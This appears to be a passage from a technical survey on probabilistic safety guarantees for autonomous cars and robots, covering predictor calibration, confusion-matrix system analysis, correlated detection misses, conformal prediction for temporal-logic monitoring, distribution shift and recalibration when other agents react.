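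These tests can miss two problems that matter for a safety requirement. A predictor that always gives the overall average, such as "99 percent safe", is calibrated even though it can't distinguish an empty road from an emergency. Averaging over all levels can also hide the rare, large errors that decide whether a threshold of 0.9999 holds. As with the earlier simulation runs, testing that threshold directly takes about 30,000 independent cases, and successive frames from one drive are not independent.

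### What a wrong variance costs

If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the stated one, a margin of 2.33 stated standard deviations equals 1.55 true ones. A Gaussian error then has a 6 percent chance of exceeding the margin, instead of the claimed 1 percent. The ratio of the true chance to the claimed one grows as the threshold gets stricter.

| Claimed failure probability | True value if the spread is 1.1 times as large | True value if the spread is 1.5 times as large | Increase at 1.5 times |
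|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% | 13.6% | 2.7 times |
| 1% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 6 times |
| 0.01% | 0.036% | 0.66% | 66 times |
| 0.0001% | 0.00078% | 0.076% | 765 times |

With the wrong variance, each of the 100 instants in the car's window can fail with probability 0.0066 instead of the 0.0001 that the equal split allows, so the guaranteed probability of a safe window falls from 0.99 to 0.34.

If the factor of 1.5 is known and constant, multiplying the window's margin by it corrects the error, raising the margin from 1.86 m to 2.79 m. But the factor usually differs from case to case, and the errors may not be Gaussian. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) points out that the Gaussian formula is exact only if the errors have the predicted covariance, which training a network doesn't ensure.

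### From a confusion matrix to a whole system

Some detectors supply a label, such as "pedestrian", without a useful probability. Engineers then measure how often each label is wrong and record this in a confusion matrix. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) uses such a matrix to calculate the probability that a whole system satisfies a formula in linear temporal logic, an older language whose basic statements are true or false and involve no measured quantities.

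In their example, a car drives along a road of 65 cells, with a sidewalk next to cell 57. The car must stop at cell 56 if a pedestrian is on the sidewalk, and must not stop there otherwise. The matrix below gives the probability of each label for each true situation.

| Label from the classifier | Pedestrian there | Other object there | Nothing there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
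| Other object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Nothing | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The method fixes the true situation, such as a pedestrian being present. For each position and speed of the car, it looks up what the controller would do after each possible label and assigns that move the label's probability from the matrix. The result is a Markov chain of positions and speeds. Standard software then computes the probability that the chain satisfies the formula.

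We can check one case by hand. The car starts in cell 1 at its top speed of 10 cells per step and can change speed by only 1 per step. It must slow down at every step to stop at cell 56, because 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. For the first nine steps, the labels "pedestrian" and "other object" both make it slow down, but at the last step only "pedestrian" makes it stop. The probability of stopping in time is

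(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 ≈ 0.0895

The paper prints this result as 0.895, which would make a car that nearly always fails look fairly safe.

Badithela and colleagues also varied the classifier's settings. Settings that detected more of the pedestrians also produced more false alarms, so the car stopped for pedestrians more often but also stopped unnecessarily more often. No setting was best for both requirements. Their analysis covers only stationary surroundings and errors in an object's label, not its position.

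### Errors that persist

The calculation multiplies the probabilities from separate frames, as if the classifier's errors were independent. But a pedestrian in a dark coat against a dark wall is likely to be hard to recognize in the next frame too. If the classifier instead keeps its first label for the whole approach, the confusion matrix is the same, but the car stops whenever that label is "pedestrian", which happens with probability 10/15, or 0.67, compared with 0.09 in the independent calculation.

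Here, assuming independence made the system look too dangerous. The same assumption makes a system look too safe when it fails only after a long run of misses. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), a car approaches a stopped car. Its software keeps tracking the stopped car through brief gaps in detection but loses it after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more misses lead to a crash. Suppose the detector misses the stopped car in 10 percent of frames.

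| How misses occur | Probability that a given run of 14 frames is all misses |
|---|---|
| Independently in each frame | 0.1¹⁴ = 10⁻¹⁴ |
| After a miss, the next frame is also a miss with probability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.025 |

Both detectors have the same overall miss rate, so a confusion matrix doesn't show the difference between them. The Markov chain method can still work if its states also record whether the detector missed the object in the previous frame. Engineers then have to use sequences of frames to measure two miss rates, one after a miss and one after a detection.

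*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) tested the effect of missed detections in simulations of one car following another. Increasing how often the detector saw the car ahead prevented more collisions only until it saw the car about 75 percent of the time. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. The relation between single misses and long gaps can also depend on conditions such as rain. *The missing link* (2021), which sets out how to argue that a perception component is safe, therefore requires a separate rule for each condition to convert error rates per frame into rates of dangerous sequences.

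Even the error rate for a single frame may not be accurate enough, because engineers often measure one confusion matrix for each range of distances. If a detector finds 99 percent of cars at 20 m and 90 percent at 30 m, an average for the whole range is too optimistic for a car that has to start braking at 30 m. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, warn that models built this way can lead to a false verdict of "safe". They replace each probability with an interval wide enough to account for both limited data and variation within a range. In tests of automatic braking, including one with the YOLO11 detector in a driving simulator, their safety estimates were cautious, while those from simpler models were not. However, an interval around a miss rate of 0.1 still doesn't cover a rate that rises to 0.9 after an earlier miss.

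### Calibration in unfamiliar conditions

Pedestrian predictors show how far stated and actual probabilities can differ. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) tested neural networks that take 3.2 s of people's walking motion and predict a Gaussian distribution for their positions over the next 4.8 s. It counted how many true positions fell within 1, 2 and 3 standard deviations in two dimensions. The figures below are for Social-LSTM, a widely used predictor.

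| Region | Share if calibrated | Actual share, average of four datasets | Actual share, ETH dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39% | 54% | 43% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86% | 78% | 67% |
| 3 standard deviations | 99% | 89% | 82% |

A region that should miss 1 percent of positions missed 11 percent on average and 18 percent on ETH, even though the training data came from the same places. The smallest region contained too many positions and the largest too few, so the predictor overestimated ordinary errors and underestimated large ones, and multiplying its standard deviations by a constant can't fix both.

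Calibration was worse in scenes that were not in the training data. For DSTIGCN, a more recent predictor, the average gap between stated and actual shares was 0.11 in familiar scenes and 0.20 in new ones. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues developed a training method that directly rewards calibration. It reduced these gaps to 0.06 and 0.15, so the improved predictor was still less well calibrated in new scenes than the original was in familiar ones.

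They also used the predictors to steer a simulated robot through recorded crowds. With the new training method, the robot using DSTIGCN hit someone in 9 percent of runs on ETH, down from 20 percent, even though DSTIGCN's average position error rose from 1.14 m to 3.25 m. Better calibration usually made the robot safer, but not always. Collisions fell in 10 of the 16 combinations of predictor and dataset and rose in 5.

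A predictor also inherits errors from the software that tracks people and vehicles. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026) finds that predictors which treat noisy tracks as exact often understate uncertainty. Which conditions are unfamiliar also depends on the component. In *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), a simple predictor's errors were almost the same in Singapore as in Boston. But when bounds designed to contain 90 percent of cars were calibrated on cars driving straight, they contained only 67 percent of turning cars.

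Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the calibration of object detectors on normal driving data and on data with simulated sensor problems such as snow and excess brightness. They also tested two corrections. The standard one adjusts each confidence score to match the success rate on recorded cases. Theirs also considers how much an object resembles the training data, so it can lower confidence when the object looks unfamiliar.

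| Detector | Correction | Calibration error, normal data | Calibration error, sensor problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | none | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera | standard | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Camera | with resemblance to training data | 3.0% | 7.2% |
| Lidar | none | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Lidar | standard | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Lidar | with resemblance to training data | 1.8% | 6.9% |

Both corrections help, but with sensor problems the remaining error is more than twice as large for the camera and almost four times as large for the lidar. Taking resemblance into account helped more when the camera detector was trained and corrected in Boston and tested in Singapore, reducing the error from 5.1 to 3.6 percent. Some detectors have much larger calibration errors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), the DETR detector's error rose from 44 percent in clear weather to 58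 percent at night, while YOLO-family detectors kept low errors throughout.

None of these calibration errors for detectors counts missed objects. They compare confidence scores with how many of the reported objects are real, so a detector that misses half the cars on the road can still get a perfect score. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that unfamiliar conditions hurt detectors mainly through misses, and that recalibration can repair the confidence scores while accuracy still falls. A missed car has no predicted position or variance, so the controller has no separation to check, and the formula can be true for every detected car even when the detector has missed the car directly ahead.

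## Guarantees from recorded runs, and what happens when conditions change

Engineers who can't trust a predictor's stated standard deviation can measure its errors on recorded runs instead. Conformal prediction uses those errors to set a bound that, with a chosen probability, the next error won't exceed. It works with any predictor, even a badly calibrated one, and doesn't assume a particular error distribution, such as a Gaussian. If the recordings include an independent measurement of the true separation, it can also account for missed cars, because a missed car counts as a large error.

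### From recorded errors to a bound

Each recorded run gets a score, a single number that is larger when the prediction was worse. For the following car, a run lasts 10 s, and the predictor forecasts the separation at all 100 instants from the measurements before the run. A suitable score is the largest amount by which the predicted separation exceeded the true one at any instant. With n recorded runs and a permitted failure probability δ, the procedure is:

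1. Compute the score of every run, leaving out runs that helped to train the predictor, because its errors on those are likely to be unusually small.
2. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
3. Compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. Use the kth smallest score as the bound C.

The score of a new run is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes only that the n recorded runs and the new run are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

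Assume for simplicity that no two scores are equal, and rank all n + 1 of them. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1, so its rank is k or lower with probability k/(n + 1). If the new score is below C, fewer than k recorded scores are smaller, so its rank is at most k. If it is above C, at least k recorded scores are smaller, so its rank is above k. Therefore

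P(new score ≤ C) = k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

Equal scores can only raise this probability.

For a threshold of 0.99 and 99 runs, k is 100 × 0.99 = 99, so the bound is the largest score. With 999 runs, the bound is the 990th smallest score, and a single extreme error no longer determines it. With 98 runs, k is still 99, which exceeds the number of scores, so there is no finite bound. Lindemann and colleagues note in their survey that n must be at least (1 − δ)/δ for the bound to be finite.

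If C is 0.9 m and the car only accepts plans whose lowest predicted separation is at least 2.9 m, a violation requires an error larger than C, which has a probability of at most 0.01. A poor predictor makes C larger, perhaps too large to be useful, but the bound still holds.

### One score for the whole window

The bound covers all 100 instants together because each run contributes only its worst error. If the worst error is at most 0.9 m, so is every other error in the window. The designer therefore doesn't have to divide the permitted failure probability among the instants. Computing 100 separate bounds, each with a failure probability of 0.0001, would take at least 9,999 recorded runs instead of 99.

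The disadvantage is that the margin is the same at every lookahead time, although predictions 10 s ahead are usually much less accurate than predictions 1 s ahead. *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by dividing each error by a typical size for its lookahead time, estimated from separate runs, before taking the maximum. If the typical sizes are 0.1 m at 1 s and 0.8 m at 10 s, and the bound on the scaled errors is 1.2, the margins are 0.12 m and 0.96 m.

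### Direct and indirect monitors

*Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways to apply conformal prediction to an STL formula while a system is running. Both use a predictor to extend the signal observed so far.

The direct method scores each run by its predicted robustness minus its true robustness. If C is 0.6 m and the predicted robustness is 1 m, the guaranteed robustness is 0.4 m. The indirect method bounds the error of the predicted signal instead. It finds the lowest robustness each predicate can have within that bound, then combines these values with the usual minimum and maximum. The formula must contain no negations, because "not" would turn a lower bound into an upper one.

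The direct method usually gives a smaller margin because it ignores errors that don't affect the verdict. If the driver ahead brakes a second later than predicted, the lowest separation may still match the prediction, making the direct error zero, while the error in the signal may be several metres during that second. The indirect method shows which predicate is at risk and when, which helps a controller change its plan. Its bound also works for any formula, while the direct method needs a new C for each one.

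Lindemann and colleagues tested the methods on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft and on two neural-network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane through a long left turn. One controller learned by imitation, and the other learned from a safety function that its designers had fitted to expert driving. All the tests used a threshold of 0.95. The table shows the results for the direct method on 100 new runs.

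| System and formula | Calibration runs | Runs within the bound | Wrong "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-16: altitude at least 750 m for the next 2 s | 5,680 | 96 | 0 |
| Imitation controller: stay within 2.25 of the lane center | 200 | 95 | 1 |
| Safety-function controller: same formula | 200 | 95 | 0 |
| Imitation controller: recover promptly from a deviation of 1.25 | 200 | 98 | 1 |
| Safety-function controller: same formula | 200 | 92 | 2 |

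The 92 in the last row is consistent with the threshold, since a bound with a true coverage of 0.95 would give a result of 92 or lower about one time in eight.

The indirect method gave no wrong "safe" verdicts for the F-16 either, but it was more cautious. It still divided the permitted failure probability among 200 instants, which left 0.00025 for each. With 5,680 runs, the required rank is 5,680, so the bound at each instant was the largest error in the data. For the cars, 200 runs would have been enough to divide the probability among at most ten instants, so Lindemann and colleagues tested only the direct method there. Scoring the worst scaled error, as Zhao and colleagues later did, removes this problem.

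According to the paper's theorem, the formula holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the predicted robustness exceeds C. But the proof only shows that, across all runs, the monitor gives a wrong "safe" verdict with probability at most δ. If the monitor calls only 10 percent of runs safe and δ is 0.05, half of those verdicts could be wrong.

### What the 99 percent averages over

The coverage probability is also an average over the calibration data. Once an engineer has recorded 99 runs, C is fixed, and the share of future runs it covers may be more or less than 99 percent. C covers less than 97 percent if all 99 recorded scores fall in the lowest 97 percent of possible scores, which happens with probability 0.97⁹⁹, or about 0.05.

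| Recorded runs | Score used as the bound | Chance that true coverage is below 0.99 | Coverage that the bound misses with a 5 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | largest | 37% | 0.970 |
| 999 | 990th | 46% | 0.984 |
| 299 | largest | 5% | 0.990 |
| 999 | 995th | 3% | 0.991 |

The last two rows use a higher rank to reach 0.99 with 95 percent confidence over the draw of calibration data. A test that allows no failures also needs 299 runs, because the calculation is the same. The survey also gives simpler formulas for the higher rank, but they need more data at these settings, about 15,000 runs for one and about 1,700 for another.

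The 0.99 is an average over situations too. If another car cuts in front in 1 percent of windows, a bound that fails at every cut-in and holds in every other window has a coverage of 0.99. Lindemann and colleagues state in their survey that a guarantee for each individual situation is impossible without further assumptions, such as a finite number of possible situations. An engineer can calibrate separately for cut-ins, but this requires at least 99 recorded cut-ins, and the car has to recognize one in time to use the right bound. Zhao and colleagues suggest dividing each error by a second predictor's estimate of its likely size. This gives wider margins in difficult situations, though the guarantee remains an average.

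A 99 percent bound for a single ten-second window of a drive guarantees nothing about a whole hour. An engineer also cannot cut one recorded hour into 360 calibration runs, because windows from the same drive are not exchangeable with a window from someone else's drive.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, score each run by its worst prediction error, so their bound applies at every replanning step. For an hour-long drive, a threshold of 0.99 requires at least 99 recorded drives of that length, and the bound must cover the worst error in nearly every drive. They calculate a separate bound for each lookahead time. Covering all 100 lookahead times at once would require scoring each run by its worst scaled error across all lookahead times as well.

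### One set of trajectories for many formulas

*pacSTL* develops the idea behind the indirect method, which is to bound the signal once and then evaluate any formula on the result. The "pac" stands for "probably approximately correct", a guarantee with separate probabilities for the new run and the calibration data. The method has four steps:

1. Collect trajectories of the system and fit a region around their states at each time step. Together the regions form a reachable tube.
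2. Count how many fresh trajectories leave the tube at any time, and use the count to calculate an upper limit ε on the probability of leaving it.
3. Find the lowest and highest robustness of each predicate within each region.
4. Combine these values with minimum and maximum into an interval for the whole formula.

If the robustness interval is entirely positive, every trajectory in the tube satisfies the formula. If it is entirely negative, they all violate it, and otherwise the verdict is undefined. A new trajectory stays in the tube with probability at least 1 − ε, and when it does, its robustness for every formula lies inside that formula's interval. The 1 − ε guarantee therefore holds for all formulas together, whereas ten direct bounds at 0.99 each guarantee only 0.90 for all ten together.

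The paper compares this with a direct calculation for a simulated quadrotor that must stay between two heights and must not move quickly while rotating quickly. Each method used 1,500 trajectories to construct its bounds and another 1,500 to test them.

| | Reachable tube | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness interval | 0.035 to 0.131 | 0.063 to 0.120 |
| Guaranteed probability | 0.909 | 0.978 |
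| Computing time | 0.4 s | 6.6 s |

The direct result has a narrower interval and a higher probability. The direct method took much longer than the tube, but 6.1 s of that time went into simulating trajectories, and anyone who keeps them can evaluate a new formula in about 0.5 s. The tube still has an advantage when engineers adjust a formula after seeing the results, because its guarantee doesn't depend on how they chose the formula.

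All 150,000 additional quadrotor trajectories had a robustness inside the tube's interval, so the lower bound of 0.909 was very cautious. One reason is that the calculation allows only a one-in-a-billion chance that unrepresentative test data make ε too small. At that level, 1,500 test trajectories can guarantee a probability of at most 0.986, even if none leaves the tube. Meeting the car's threshold of 0.99 would take at least 2,062 test trajectories.

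*pacSTL* omits a comparison with conformal prediction because existing conformal methods for reachable sets generally give only average coverage. But conformal prediction gives the same kind of two-part guarantee as *pacSTL* when it uses a higher rank, so a comparison was possible.

The tube is more clearly useful for ships. A vessel's motion doesn't depend on its position or heading on the map, so the software can compute the tube in advance, then shift and rotate it to match the current encounter. Evaluating a formula for a dangerous head-on approach took 82 ms on average. The ship could turn away as soon as the interval included positive values, which meant danger was possible, or wait until the whole interval was positive.

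### Tolerating a stated amount of change

Both the tube and ordinary conformal prediction assume that conditions stay the same after calibration. Zhao and colleagues relax this assumption by letting the designer state how much conditions may change. One of their measures is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new conditions give to any event. If this distance is at most ε, an error above C is at most ε more likely than before. The designer therefore calibrates for a failure probability of δ − ε:

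k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ + ε)⌉

With 999 runs, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.005, the bound is the 995th smallest score instead of the 990th. An ε of 0.005 would cover a car that makes one drive in 200 on ice, even if none of the recordings include ice. If the car makes one drive in 50 on ice, ε is 0.02, which exceeds δ, so no finite bound exists.

Even a small physical change can exceed this allowance. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a simulated Franka robot arm carries a box to a target and must move slowly near a human inspector. During calibration, the box started at a random point in a square with 20 cm sides. For the test, they moved the square 1 cm along each axis. The two squares overlap over 0.95², or about 90 percent, of their area, so the distance between the distributions of starting points is almost 0.10, about ten times the maximum allowed for a threshold of 0.99.

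The distance between the distributions of scores can be smaller, since different starting points may lead to similar errors. Zhao and colleagues estimated it as 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the indirect one, which was tolerable because the threshold was only 0.8. In 50 repetitions with 1,500 calibration runs each, the indirect methods covered more than the required 80 percent. In a simpler example, Zhao and colleagues raised the standard deviation of the noise in an aircraft's altitude from 3 to 3.5 feet. The direct bound then needed a correction to reach 80 percent coverage, while the indirect bounds were conservative enough without one.

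Zhao and colleagues estimated the change for the robot arm by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones. An engineer with 800 runs from the new conditions could calibrate on those directly. The correction is most useful when there are no runs from the new conditions, but the engineer must then choose ε by judgment. Zhao and colleagues describe ε as a tuning parameter in practice.

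In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) make up for missing data with a diffusion model, a type of neural network that generates new examples. They use the corrected form of conformal prediction to allow for differences between the generated trajectories and real ones. Their planner remained safe under several kinds of change in ORCA, a simulator of moving agents that avoid one another. On a real road, someone would still have to justify the assumed limit on how much the generated and real trajectories differ.

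Other work from 2026 applies conformal prediction to learned formulas and learned controllers. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) deals with STL formulas inferred from data by software, which can be easy to read but give unreliable verdicts. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) monitors a controller that learned by trial and error. If the lowest robustness within the bound is negative, it triggers a safety override. A negative value means only that the bound no longer rules out a violation, although the paper describes it as a sign that one is imminent, so some overrides will be unnecessary. Overrides also change how the system behaves, so runs recorded without them may no longer be representative.

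### When others react to the controller

A similar change can occur in traffic when a controller starts using its own error bound. The bound makes the car keep a larger distance, other drivers move into the gap, and the old recordings no longer match their behavior. New recordings lead to a new bound, which changes the car's driving again.

Binny and Dixit repeat this cycle until the bound stops changing, moving only part of the way to the new bound each time to avoid overshooting. They simulated three vehicles that crossed paths while each predicted the others' movements. The permitted miss rate was 10 percent.

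| Method | Positions outside the bound | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error bound | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated calibration and retraining of the predictor | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

With two vehicles, by contrast, a single calibration made the bound too large. Only 0.3 percent of positions were outside it, although 15 percent was permitted, and the vehicles sometimes blocked each other because they were too cautious. It is therefore hard to tell in advance whether reactions will make an old bound too small or too large.

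The miss rates in the table count individual predictions, whereas the theory concerns whole runs, so the share of runs with at least one miss may be much higher. The process may also not settle. Binny and Dixit prove that it settles if each change in the bound causes a smaller change in the next one. But when they continued beyond four rounds without retraining, the bound began to move again.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, want a guarantee in every round, not only at the end. They start with a very cautious safety radius around the other agents' predicted paths. After each round they recalibrate, then add a margin for how much the others might react to the next change of plan. Let r be the old radius, q the newly calibrated one, and κ a limit on how far the others' paths can shift for each metre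 of change in the radius. If q is smaller than r, the next radius r′ must satisfy r′ = q + κ(r − r′), which gives

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

In a test with simulated quadcopters, r was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6, so the next radius was 3.82 m. The radius fell to about 1 m after five rounds.

They also simulated a car and a pedestrian who backs away from it, using a predictor that ignored this reaction. The target was to keep the pedestrian's whole path within the radius in 90 percent of runs. With the extra margin, the method met the target in every round, and the radius settled at about 0.78. When they recalibrated without the margin, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered later. With a single calibration, it fell almost to zero and stayed there. Low coverage doesn't necessarily mean collisions here, because the pedestrian leaves the predicted path by moving away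 from the car.

The quadcopter test used five other aircraft that flew learned navigation policies. The method kept coverage above 90 percent and had no collisions, but the simpler rules had none either. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues explain that the other aircraft had learned to avoid collisions with aircraft that do the same, so they barely reacted when the quadcopter changed its plan. The test therefore doesn't show that the extra margin was necessary. The value κ = 0.6 is also too large for their proof that the radius settles, which requires κ below 1/3.

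The calculation for several aircraft also has a gap. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues compute a 90 percent bound for each of the five aircraft and use the largest, so that safety holds for all five together. But each aircraft's error can exceed its bound in a different 10 percent of runs, so the joint guarantee is only 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Scoring each run by the worst error among the five aircraft, before sorting the scores, would restore the 90 percent guarantee.

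The method also assumes that a small change in the plan causes only a small change in the others' behavior. A pedestrian at a curb may wait if the car approaches at 30 km/h and step out if it approaches at 29, and no useful value of κ covers such a jump. The guarantee applies to a plan that stays fixed for a whole round, so it doesn't cover the following car, whose controller replans every 0.1 s.
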